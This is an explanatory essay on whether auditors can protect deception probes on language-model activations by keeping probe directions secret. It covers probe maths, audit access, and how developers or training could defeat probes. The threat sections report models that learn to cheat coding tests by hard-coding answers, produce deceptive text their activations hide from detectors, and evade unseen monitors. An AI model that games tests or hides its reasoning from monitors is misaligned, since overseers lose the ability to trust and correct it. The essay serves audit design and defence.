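# Does keeping audit probe directions secret protect against activation obfuscation?

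## What a probe audit measures and why its directions might be hidden

An AI audit is a structured test of a model for risks such as deception or discrimination, usually by someone outside the company that built it. Most audits judge a model by what it writes, but a probe audit examines the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. A language model processes text as short pieces called tokens, and each layer of the network represents each token as a long vector of numbers, called an activation. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to score whether a property, such as deception, is present. If activations differ between honest replies and lies, a probe can in principle detect a lie that reads exactly like the truth.

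A probe audit involves a developer, who trained the model and holds its weights (the learned parameters that determine what it computes), and an auditor, who must judge the model without owning it. Some auditors can run the model and record any activations they like. Others may receive only the probe's scores. In that case, the developer or a secure enclave computes the activations, applies the probe and sends the auditor the results. A secure enclave is isolated hardware that runs agreed code on both parties' private inputs and can prove which code it ran.

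The developer under audit also trains the model. If it knows what the probe reads, its training may, deliberately or not, cause activation obfuscation, which is a change in a model's activations that lowers a probe's score while the behaviour the probe should detect remains. One proposed defence is for the auditor to keep the probe secret, and how well this works depends on what a probe computes.

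### From labelled examples to a score

To train a probe, the auditor needs texts with known labels, such as replies in which the model lied and replies in which it was honest. A false statement is a lie only if the model knows it is false, so labeling takes some care. *Did you lie?* (2026), a comparison of lie detectors, kept only generated replies where the model knew the true answer under a harmless prompt, with at least 1,000 examples per label. The auditor then runs every text through the model and records the activation at a chosen layer, at a single token or averaged over several.

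The last step is to find a direction that separates the two groups. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which compares kinds of deception probe, describes two standard methods. The simpler one subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive activation. The other, logistic regression, models the probability of deception as σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w is a weight vector, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to fit the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. Both methods produce a weight vector, which is the probe direction. The probe scores an activation by taking its dot product with that direction and adding a constant.

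Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but three are enough for the arithmetic. Take the activation (2, −1, 0.5), the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a constant of zero:

2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.2 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.4

The third coordinate has zero weight, so the activation (2, −1, 50) also scores 0.4. In general, a linear probe measures activations along only one direction, so a change at right angles to that direction does not affect the score. An auditor with one probe therefore measures one quantity out of thousands, and a developer that knows the probe's direction knows which quantity is being measured.

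Probe directions do not transfer well between models either. *Did you lie?* trained separate probes for each model, including each fine-tuned version, rather than reusing the original model's probes. An auditor who does the same needs activations from the audited model before there is a direction to keep secret.

### From scores to a verdict

A probe flags a case when its score is at or above a chosen threshold, so a score of 0.4 means little until someone sets one. The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that the probe flags, and recall is the share of bad cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so recall is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate. The usual practice is to fix the false-positive rate first, often at 1%, and then report recall at that rate. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a study of deception probes, sets its thresholds on Alpaca, a collection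 of ordinary instructions and replies. At a 1% rate, an auditor who scans 100,000 innocent replies still has 1,000 false alarms to read.

AUROC summarises a probe's performance over all thresholds as the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. Sameni (2025) shows in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case outscores a randomly chosen clean one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

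Separation, written d′, is the distance between the probe's average scores on bad and clean cases, in standard deviations. If both groups of scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same variance, d′ determines everything else. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below z; thus Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(2.33) ≈ 0.99. Subtract a random clean score from a random bad one, and the difference has mean d′ and standard deviation √2. The chance that it is positive is the AUROC:

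AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

*HalluTracer* (2026), on predicting whether a model's answer will be true, derives the same expression for a linear probe. For recall, put the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the clean average, where only 1% of clean scores exceed it. Bad scores centre on d′, so the share of them above the threshold is

recall at 1% false positives = Φ(d′ − 2.33)

which is a special case of the curve that Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, give for any false-positive rate. Some values:

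| d′ | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

At this threshold, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 misses nearly two thirds of the bad cases. The table also shows that if obfuscation during training lowers d′ from 3 to 2, AUROC falls by 0.06 while recall falls by half, so an auditor who tracks only AUROC could mistake a serious loss for a minor one.

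Real scores need not be normally distributed, and recall at a 1% false positive rate depends on the far tail of the clean scores, where the assumption of normality is least safe. Without that assumption, recall at one threshold only loosely constrains AUROC. By Sameni's bounds, a probe that catches 37% of bad cases at a 1% false positive rate could have an AUROC anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.99. An audit should therefore measure recall directly and use the formulas as a rough check.

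In 2024, Anthropic reported AUROCs above 0.99 for difference-of-averages probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when given a hidden cue. It left open whether naturally arising deception would be as easy to detect.

### Why auditors want internal access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the early case that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them submit inputs and read outputs. Auditors can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. The more important problem here is that a developer with information about the tests can change the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The paper classes some access to activations as "grey-box" and reserves "white-box" for full access to the system, including weights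 and the ability to fine-tune.

More recent experiments put numbers on the benefit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural-network probes to detect lies by four open-weight language models, varying how far into each model the probe could reach. Opening the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data did not, on average, make up for missing access: 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layer gave 0.90, against 0.92 for 100 transcripts with one. (Mistral was an exception, where data could substitute.)

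Goyal and colleagues also simulated, using small classifiers, a cheating developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. When the auditor saw only the final prediction, detection stayed at chance regardless of data or compute. Detection improved as the auditor saw more of the internals. Their explanation is that faking many layers of activations consistently is harder than flipping an output. This gives probes only limited support, because the developer swapped responses and did not retrain the model to change its activations. Retraining of that kind is the threat a secret direction is supposed to counter.

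The lie-detection probes performed poorly on new types of lie even without obfuscation. With maximum data and full access, their average AUROC was 0.99 on the type of lie in the training set and 0.67 on new types. Under the equal-variance formulas, those figures correspond to recall of roughly 83% and 4% at a 1% false positive rate.

Outside auditors have mostly lacked access to model internals. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, found that external assessments most often examined only inputs and outputs, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published in January, describes outsiders' access as still at the developer's discretion. But in October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access close to that of its own staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which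 relays a TechCrunch report. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three research labs: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering its assessors model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs". That wording gives OpenAI considerable discretion over what it shares. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce can access only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand, and that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Under terms like these, an auditor could plausibly receive scores that the developer computed on its own machines.

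### Secret, held-out and independent

The warning about known tests applies to activations as well as outputs. A developer that knows a probe direction can train against it, by rewarding low scores or by choosing the version of the model that scores lowest. Scores then fall, perhaps because the model lies less or because the probe no longer detects its lies, and the scores don't show which. The claim to be tested is that if the auditor keeps the direction secret from the developer, the developer cannot train against it, and a pass again counts as independent evidence.

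A probe is secret if the auditor holds it and the developer does not see its direction, training data or individual scores. The scores must be hidden because a developer with enough of them, and the matching activations, could solve for the direction. Even when a probe is secret, the developer may still have acted on the auditor's verdicts.

Suppose the developer submits ten versions of a model, learns only whether each one passed, and releases one that did. The direction is still secret, but the probe has helped select the model, so it is no longer a held-out probe (one never used to train or select the model). If each version independently had a 10% chance of passing for reasons unrelated to honesty, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

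A probe can also be held-out without being secret. An auditor might publish a direction and the developer might keep it out of training, but outsiders would then need the developer's word or its records to confirm this. Outsiders do sometimes receive such records. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes terms under which Apollo receives training data and records of interventions in training. Goodfire's assignment, however, includes monitoring training runs and debugging undesired behaviour, and a probe that guides the debugging of a run is not held-out from that run, even if the people who operate it are independent.

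An independent probe is one that still works when the developer's own probes and monitors have stopped working. A probe can be secret and held-out without being independent. For example, suppose the developer trains against the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) while the auditor keeps (0.8, 0.6, 0) secret. Both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is 0.96, so they point almost the same way, and shifting activations along the developer's direction moves the auditor's score 96% as much as the developer's. The training therefore largely defeats the auditor's probe, even though the developer never saw it.

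An auditor who applies a published method to public examples may well find a direction close to one the developer already has. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight published probes for truth, lies and deception. All eight were linear, and they differed most in the composition of their training data. Unusual training data would help make the auditor's direction different, but the poor transfer that Goyal and colleagues measured suggests that a probe trained on an unusual kind of lie may miss the kind that matters. Even probes at right angles can fail together through feedback spillover, in which training against one measure makes another, never trained on, less reliable.

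## Deciding which threats a secret direction can stop

Hiding a probe direction keeps one piece of information from the developer, so it can prevent only the failures that depend on that information. A probe can come to fail in at least five ways:

| How the probe comes to fail | Information required | Does hiding the direction remove the threat? | Deliberate or accidental? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model on the probe's score | The scores, or the direction from which to compute them | Yes, if the auditor hides the scores too | Either |
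| The developer picks among versions of the model by score | Scores or pass/fail verdicts, or the direction | Only if the auditor also withholds results until the developer has committed to a version | Either |
| The developer presents a different model, or altered activations, at the audit | That an audit is under way | No. The auditor needs proof of which model ran | Usually deliberate |
| Training against some other measure changes the model | Only the other measure | No | Usually accidental |
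| The model has acquired a general ability to hide the property | Nothing about the secret probe | No | Either |

A probe failure is deliberate here if the developer intends the probe to miss something, and accidental if the model changes for another reason and this breaks the probe.

### Training on the score and choosing by it

A developer can train against a probe without knowing its direction. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards outputs that earn more reward. The developer needs only a number for each output, and a probe's score can be part of that number. In the Aether Research experiments reported in *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, the reward depended on a monitor's suspicion score, however that score was calculated. Hiding the direction therefore doesn't prevent this kind of training if the auditor returns a score for every reply.

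Individual scores also let the developer work out the direction, because each score and its activation give one linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant b. If activations have 4,096 coordinates, there are 4,097 unknowns, and the scores from 4,097 sufficiently varied replies determine them exactly. A large audit could easily use that many replies. If the auditor reports only the average score, the developer gets a single equation, and if the auditor reports only a pass or fail, the developer gets an inequality.

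A developer may have good reasons to want to train on a probe's scores. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study of training against deception detectors, found that a strong enough detector penalty can produce honest behaviour if training also limits how far the model departs from its original outputs. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some measures of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) do more good in training, while others are better kept out of it. An auditor could reasonably give the developer a probe for these reasons. The model might well improve, but the auditor would then need a different probe to check whether it had.

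Choosing among finished versions puts less pressure on the probe, because the developer can only pick from what training has already produced. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the Alignment Forum, starts from a case in which 90% of a developer's training ideas would produce a misaligned AI. Write p for the share of versions that are aligned, a for the chance that an aligned version passes the test, and m for the chance that a misaligned one does. Among the versions that pass, the aligned share is

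pa / (pa + (1 − p)m)

With p = 0.1, a = 0.9 and m = 0.1, that is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), so selection raises the aligned share from 10% to 50%. Selection helps much less when the test is weak and few versions are aligned. If 1% of versions are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass, the share rises to about 2%, a figure accepted in the same post.

The post compares this to looking for a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a phrase will probably find one. Their answers are good evidence only because they had no chance to prepare. Bob's method, which corresponds to training on the test, is to put up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person who can say a given sentence in French at the next corner. He gets whoever walks past first, because anyone can look up the translation on the way.

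The formula treats each version as a fresh draw, and on that assumption the number of versions tried makes no difference to the odds for one that passes. But the auditor may suspect that the developer's whole method is at fault and yields a dishonest model every time. Suppose the auditor thinks this exactly as likely as a method that always yields honest models, and honest and dishonest versions again pass 90% and 10% of the time. If the developer submits one version and it passes, the probability that the method is honest rises from 50% to 90%. If the developer submits ten and at least one passes, the probability is only 61%, since a dishonest method would get a pass in ten attempts about 65% of the time. (This assumes independent results. Versions of one model resemble each other, so the real loss is probably smaller.)

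In practice, selection can turn into training, because a developer that learns a version has failed will usually change something and try again. *Held out monitors* points out that a few checks during a training run could catch a monitor that is starting to degrade, but that such checks easily become hill-climbing, in which the developer keeps whatever changes improve the result. This can happen even if the direction stays secret. To prevent it, the auditor has to control when the developer learns the results, so the audit's reporting rules need to cover repeated submissions.

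### Meta and the searches of Japanese regulators

Companies can learn what an auditor checks by watching the auditor work. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a public database of its advertisements called the Ad Library, which anyone can search by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators used these searches as a simple test of how well Meta kept out scam advertisements, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity.

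Jeff Horwitz described Meta's response in a Reuters article of 31 December 2025, which was based on internal documents and is reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often searched in the Ad Library to find fraudulent advertisements. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted apparent scams from both the library and Meta's platforms. According to a memo, they found fewer than 100 in one week and none in the last four days of that week. A prominent legislator praised the decline, and Japan did not impose the verification rule, though it may have had other reasons. Meta then built keyword lists for other countries, which one document described as "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

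Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that this was not misleading because the company removes the advertisements from its systems as well as from the search results. Each deletion may have been a real improvement, but the searches were no longer a fair sample. Suppose a country has 10,000 scam advertisements and searches for popular keywords find 1,000 of them. If Meta deletes those 1,000, the same searches will find no scams, even though 90% remain. Similarly, training against a known probe direction can produce a clean score along the one direction the auditor measures while changing little elsewhere.

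*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites the case to show how easily a company can manipulate an audit when it can observe the queries. The paper describes the keywords as the regulators' own. The Reuters account is slightly different. Meta took the most common terms among Japanese users and believed that regulators were seeing the same results, so it needed only a good guess at the regulators' list. An AI developer could likewise guess at a secret direction if the auditor built the probe from public examples by a published method.

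Meta also changed the library so that each new search triggered a second round of enforcement on the advertisements it returned, so even a keyword nobody had predicted would be a fair test only once. In a probe audit, the texts on which the auditor runs the model correspond to these keywords. If the developer's machines process those texts, the developer can read them even if it never learns the direction. It could then train the model to behave well on those texts and leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged. The texts therefore need protection too, and Godinot and colleagues propose a cryptographic way to conceal which queries count.

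According to the documents, the aim in Japan was to make problem advertisements "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", which is deliberate adaptation. A company could also adapt to an audit without intending to. If its engineers receive a list of failed audit items every month and fix each one, the model will gradually fit the audit, even if nobody involved thinks of this as gaming. Godinot and colleagues allow for both when they write that providers may manipulate an audit "intentionally or inadvertently". Penalties and contract terms can deter a developer that knows it is cheating, but they do little about engineers who believe they are fixing bugs. Withholding the information works against both kinds of adaptation, and the auditor doesn't have to prove intent.

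### Proving which model ran

A developer can also leave its product unchanged and show the auditor something else. It only needs to know that an audit is under way, and Godinot and colleagues note that regulatory audits are typically declared or easy to detect.

Secrecy helps a little if the developer computes the activations itself. A developer that knew the direction could change only the component of each activation that affects the score. Without knowing the direction, the developer can still run a better-behaved model on the auditor's texts and report that model's activations instead. Every probe would then score genuine activations from the wrong model, whichever direction the auditor had kept secret.

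Changing a few answers can be enough to pass an audit that examines only outputs. Godinot and colleagues give the example of a fairness audit that compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, one changed answer moves a group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005. A company whose gap exceeds the permitted limit by 0.01 can therefore pass by changing two answers.

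Access to activations makes substitution harder to hide but does not reliably expose it. In the response-swapping simulation by Goyal and colleagues, the developer substituted the response to a nearby input that produced the opposite prediction with similar confidence. Averaged over all the data and compute budgets tested, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the chance AUROC of 0.50, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. Full access therefore gave an AUROC of about 0.69, which under the equal-variance formulas corresponds to catching roughly 5% of substitutions at a 1% false-positive rate. The average includes auditors with very little data, and those with larger budgets did better. But the classifiers had only five input features, so the result can't be taken as a detection rate for language models.

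Mismatches can also be accidental. Godinot and colleagues note that a Facebook algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation. A developer that updates its model often could send an auditor an old version by mistake.

The direct remedy is to commit the developer to one model before the audit. The developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. The auditor then needs proof that weights with this fingerprint produced the activations and that the deployed product uses the same weights. Godinot and colleagues review two ways to guarantee this. A zero-knowledge proof can show the auditor, without revealing the weights, that a stated computation took place, but it needs the developer's active cooperation and can add a great deal of computation. Secure hardware requires the auditor to trust the manufacturer.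 An auditor who holds the weights and runs the model needs neither method for the audit itself, and only has to establish that the product uses the same weights.

### Changes that need no knowledge of the probe

A probe may stop working even if the developer never learns its direction, sees no scores and submits the right model, because training changes how a model represents things. *The Obfuscation Atlas* studied this in a coding environment where models naturally learn to cheat by writing the expected test answers into their programs. Some models came to produce deceptive text while their activations no longer triggered the detector. Drift in the models' representations during reinforcement learning caused this, with or without a penalty from the detector. Without the penalty, training used no information about the detector, so secrecy could not have prevented the change. The result comes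 from one kind of task, and other training may cause more or less drift.

Drift can lower a probe's recall even if its direction never leaks. Suppose that before training, the average lie differs from the average honest reply by 3 standard deviations along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and that scores vary equally in every direction. The auditor's probe uses this direction, so its d′ is 3 and it catches 75% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. Training then rotates the difference to (0, 0.8, 0.6) without shrinking it. The dot product of the two directions is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the old probe's d′ falls to 3 × 0.64 = 1.92 and its recall to about 34%. The model's lies are still as distinct from its honest replies as before, so a probe fitted to the new activations would again have a d′ of 3. An auditor who keeps one direction secret for a year and applies it to each new version could lose more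 than half of the probe's recall this way.

Refitting works only if the difference still exists. Training against another measure can shrink it, and developers train on many measures. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* notes that an ordinary training objective already contains many proxies for alignment, since very few things have exactly zero correlation with alignment. A promise never to train on the auditor's probe therefore doesn't cover related measures, such as the developer's own deception monitor. Feedback spillover from one of those could damage a probe the developer has never seen.

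Secrecy can even make accidental damage harder to catch. A developer that wants to preserve the auditor's probe cannot check whether a training change has harmed it without seeing results. Regular results would let the developer stop a bad run early, but it could also start optimizing its training for better results. The auditor could instead privately test intermediate versions of the model and intervene only when the probe fails, though each intervention would still give the developer some information.

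The remaining threat is a model that can hide a property from monitors in general. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports training models to evade monitors they had never encountered. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) also found that evasion carried over to unseen monitors of the same design. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2026) found some monitor designs more robust than others. *Out of Context Obfuscation* found that a model could not evade a monitor using facts about the monitor alone.

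In all of this work, researchers set out to produce or test evasion, so the results show that the ability is possible but not how often ordinary training creates it. A model with this ability could pass a secret probe as easily as a published one, so tighter secrecy would not help, though a probe of a different design might. Before relying on either probe, the auditor would have to test it on replies from the finished model that are already known to be lies.

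## What is proved about hiding a test from the party tested

Two groups of mathematical results bear on whether secrecy helps a tester. One concerns audits for discrimination, in which a company alters its answers to pass, and these results mostly favour secrecy. The other concerns people who change their own details to satisfy a rule, such as a bank's rule for granting loans, and these results mostly count against secrecy. Neither group covers a network that training has changed, so how far they apply to probes depends on which of their assumptions still hold.

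### Hiding what the auditor expects

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform whose model makes yes-or-no decisions about people. An auditor checks whether two groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate, a standard called demographic parity. The platform may show the auditor different decisions from those it gives its users, so the auditor has to check both that the decisions are fair and that they match what users receive.

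For the second check, the auditor uses an auditor prior, the set of models it could reasonably expect to see given what it knows about the task. If the platform moderates posts, for example, the auditor may know of posts that any competent filter would let through. Answers that fit no model in the set are evidence of manipulation. The theory assumes that the set contains the platform's real model, so an honest platform never looks dishonest. It also assumes that the set contains at least one fair model, since otherwise the auditor could judge the platform unfair without an audit.

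Under these assumptions, a platform that knows the auditor's prior can always pass. The platform knows the definition of fairness, so it knows which models are fair. If it also knows which models the auditor expects, it can find one that is both fair and expected, and give the answers that model would give. The second assumption guarantees that at least one such model exists. The result holds whatever form the prior takes. An auditor who builds expectations from a public dataset is exposed, because the platform can download the same data.

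The proposed solution is therefore a private prior. The auditor secretly collects labelled examples and expects the platform's model to have an error below a threshold τ on them. The platform no longer knows which models the auditor expects, so its best option is to start from its real answers and change as few as possible until they look fair.

We can see how often this fails by treating each possible list of answers as a point in space. The expected models fill a ball of radius τ around the auditor's labels, and the fair models form a flat surface that cuts through the ball. The platform moves from its real position straight to the surface, and the auditor catches it if it lands outside the ball.

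Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that the real model is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The detection rate is then the share of points in the ball that the platform's move would take outside it. That share depends on the number of queries and on δ/τ, where δ is the distance from the auditor's labels to the fair surface. If δ equals τ, the surface only touches the ball, and the auditor catches every manipulation. If δ is zero, the auditor's labels are perfectly fair, and the auditor catches no manipulation because a move towards fairness never leaves the ball. Between these extremes, the detection rate rises steeply with the number of queries. When δ is half of τ, the calculated rate is one in eight for three queries and over 99.9% for a hundred.

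Real models need not be spread evenly through such a ball, and the experiments were less encouraging. The researchers trained models to predict employment from US census data and to recognise attributes such as smiling in celebrity photographs. They faked fair answers with four published methods for repairing unfair models, since repair and manipulation both involve finding the smallest change that makes the answers fair. These methods could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups.

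They then gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 private examples and set τ at the error rate of the best model they could train. For smiling, the gap that a platform could hide fell to zero as the number of examples increased. In the other three settings, the platform could still hide some of the gap even when the auditor had 5,000 examples. Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models make few errors and the auditor can set τ low. On harder tasks, honest models make more errors that the auditor has to tolerate, which lets a platform hide part of the gap.

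### Hiding which answers count

An auditor can also let the provider see every question but hide which answers the audit will use. Godinot and colleagues built such an oblivious audit in August 2026. The provider and the auditor first agree on a large candidate set of queries. The provider answers all of them and sends a cryptographic digest that commits it to those answers. The auditor then picks a smaller audit set at random, fetches only those answers, and computes the gap between groups.

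The fetching step uses private information retrieval, a technique for reading one entry of a database without revealing which one. Suppose the provider's answers are (1, 0, 1, 1) and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the list (0, 0, 1, 0) with each number encrypted. The provider multiplies each encrypted number by the corresponding answer and adds the results. The encryption permits this arithmetic without decryption, so the provider returns an encrypted 1 without learning which position the auditor chose.

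Retrieval with this method is fast. Retrieving from a 128 KiB database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each, took about 1 millisecond and 8 KiB of traffic. Retrieval took 0.12 seconds at 1 GiB and 3.6 seconds at 8 GiB. These times exclude preparing the database and running the model on every candidate query.

To catch altered answers, the auditor also needs canaries. These are queries whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because it put them to the public product. If the provider alters m of n answers and the auditor has k canaries, the chance that at least one canary exposes the provider is

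1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the probability that the provider cannot recognise a canary. In the earlier fairness audit, where altering two of 400 answers hid a disparity of 0.01, an auditor with 20 unrecognisable canaries (q = 1) catches the provider 9.5% of the time. If the provider had to alter 40 answers, the auditor would catch it 88% of the time. To reach 88% against two altered answers, the formula asks for about 420 canaries, which is more than the audit has queries.

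The oblivious audit is meant to force the provider to alter more answers. Let d be the true gap on the candidate set and ε the largest gap the auditor permits. Let N_min be the size of the smaller group in the candidate set and n_min its size in the audit set. Godinot and colleagues prove that a provider can pass with probability at least 1 − α by altering this many answers:

(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/α) / n_min)) × N_min

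The square root is a safety margin, needed because the gap in a random audit set varies by chance. To pass reliably, a provider has to bring the gap on the whole candidate set well below the limit.

With 2,000 candidate queries and an audit set of 400, both evenly split between the groups, and α at 5%, the margin is 0.209. To hide a disparity of 0.01, the provider alters about 220 answers, or 11% of the candidate set, and 20 canaries detect the changes about 90% of the time.

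That figure overstates how well the method works, because the theorem gives a sufficient number of changes, and fewer may be enough. By a rough normal approximation with both groups' rates near one half, about 84 changes would give the same 95% chance of passing, and 20 canaries would catch those 58% of the time. A provider that accepts a lower chance of passing needs fewer still. Ten changes bring the gap exactly to the limit, so the provider passes about half the time. Ten in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400, so the canaries again catch the changes only 9.5% of the time. Hiding the audit set therefore makes cheating easier to detect only if the provider insists on a high chance of passing.

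The experiments used data on credit-card defaults, criminal risk scores (COMPAS) and hate speech on Twitter (HateDay). In each, the provider tried to hide half of its real gap, and the candidate set was twice the size of the audit set. Three of the seven settings show the range:

| Data and groups compared | Answers altered, audit set known | Answers altered, audit set hidden | Caught by 50 canaries, known | Caught by 50 canaries, hidden |
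|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The proportion of altered answers roughly doubles in every row, largely because of the set-up. In all seven settings the safety margin was larger than the permitted gap, so no number of changes could meet the theorem's condition. The paper instead counts the changes needed to remove the gap entirely. Removing the whole gap takes twice the proportion of changes that removing half of it does. A stricter or looser limit would have given a different ratio.

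The HateDay result is poor because the gap was small and the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidate set, so a few changes had a large effect on that group's rate. The paper recommends a large, representative candidate set and a balanced sample from it. It also acknowledges that the provider still sees every candidate query and can adjust its answers to all of them, however it answers other queries. An auditor could avoid this by having the provider run the model on encrypted queries, but that is much slower and often requires changes to the model.

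### The price of opacity

Research on strategic classification is less favourable to secrecy. In this research, a firm classifies people by a rule, and people spend money or effort changing their details to get a better outcome. For example, a loan applicant might open extra credit cards to improve their credit score without becoming more likely to repay. A firm that expects this can set a stricter rule.

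Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked whether such a firm should also hide its rule. People who don't know the rule will guess it from the decisions they see around them and respond to that guess. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the firm's error rate when people respond to their guess minus its error rate when they respond to the true rule. If this difference is positive, the firm would make fewer errors by publishing its rule.

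A small error in the guess can have a large effect. Suppose applicants' scores follow a standard normal distribution and those who score 0 or above are creditworthy. Raising a score by one point costs 1 and approval is worth 2, so nobody will raise their score by more than two points. The bank therefore sets its bar at 2. If it publishes the bar, every creditworthy applicant below 2 raises their score to 2 and passes, nobody below 0 does so, and the bank makes no errors.

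Now suppose the bank hides the bar and applicants guess 1.9. A bar at 1.9 would misclassify only applicants with scores between 1.9 and 2, who make up 0.6% of the total. But creditworthy applicants below 1.9 raise their scores to exactly 1.9, those between 1.9 and 2 stay where they are, and both groups fail. The bank refuses everyone who started between 0 and 2, and its error rate rises from zero to 48%. A guess that is slightly too high does less damage. If applicants guess 2.1, only those between 0 and 0.1 give up, and the error rate is 4%.

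Ghalme and colleagues simulated this case, letting each applicant learn from a sample of earlier decisions. The price of opacity was about 0.5 when applicants saw few examples. It levelled off near 0.3 at around 100 examples, even though applicants' guesses about the decision rule were almost exact by then. They also measured the price of opacity on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, using a strategy-resistant method that Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016. It was about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few earlier decisions and still about 4 when they saw 4,096.

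They prove that secrecy raises the firm's error rate whenever the share of people whose outcome it changes is more than twice the error rate under publication. Each changed outcome is either a new error or the correction of an old one. Corrections cannot outnumber the old errors, so if there are more than twice as many changes as old errors, most of the changes must be new errors.

The price of opacity can also be negative. In this model, secrecy can only turn passes into refusals, because someone who knows the rule will find a worthwhile way to pass if there is one, while someone who is guessing may miss it. If more of the people refused because of secrecy are unqualified than qualified, secrecy reduces the firm's errors. Suppose the bank in the example had carelessly set its bar at 0.5. If the bar is published, everyone from −1.5 upwards passes, and 43% of applicants are unqualified people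 who get a loan. If the bar is hidden and applicants guess 0.4, the bank refuses everyone below 0.5, and its only errors are the 19% of applicants who are creditworthy but score below the bar. The price of opacity is therefore about −0.24.

So in this model, secrecy never lets through an unqualified person who would otherwise have failed. The only errors it adds are cases where the firm refuses a qualified person. The price of opacity counts both kinds of error equally, but an auditor may well think it worse to pass a dishonest model than to fail an honest one. For that auditor, secrecy could still be worthwhile even when the price of opacity is positive.

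Hiding the rule does damage because the firm no longer knows how people will respond. If the firm could predict what people would guess the rule to be, the usual guarantees for learning a strategy-resistant rule would apply again. Secrecy also may not last. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project collected credit data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the country's secret credit score.

### Partial disclosure and repeated tests

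Firms can also reveal part of a rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), a firm may announce a set of possible rules as long as it includes the real one. In one example, two thirds of applicants are qualified, and the rest can imitate them by spending three quarters of what a favourable decision is worth. If the firm publishes its rule, the unqualified applicants imitate the qualified ones and pass, so the firm is right two thirds of the time. No other rule available to the firm would be more accurate if published.

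Suppose instead that applicants know only that the firm uses either this rule or its opposite, and think the two equally likely. Imitation then costs three quarters of the prize and leaves the chance of winning it at one half, so nobody imitates and the firm judges everyone correctly. Cohen and colleagues compare partial disclosure to an employer telling job candidates which topics to expect but not the exact questions. An auditor could similarly tell a developer that it will test for deception without revealing the probe.

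When tests are repeated, there is again a case for publishing them. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a firm that judges people one at a time and improves its rule after each mistake. People know all of its past rules but not the current one. They respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule counts for γ times as much as the one that followed it, with γ between 0 and 1.

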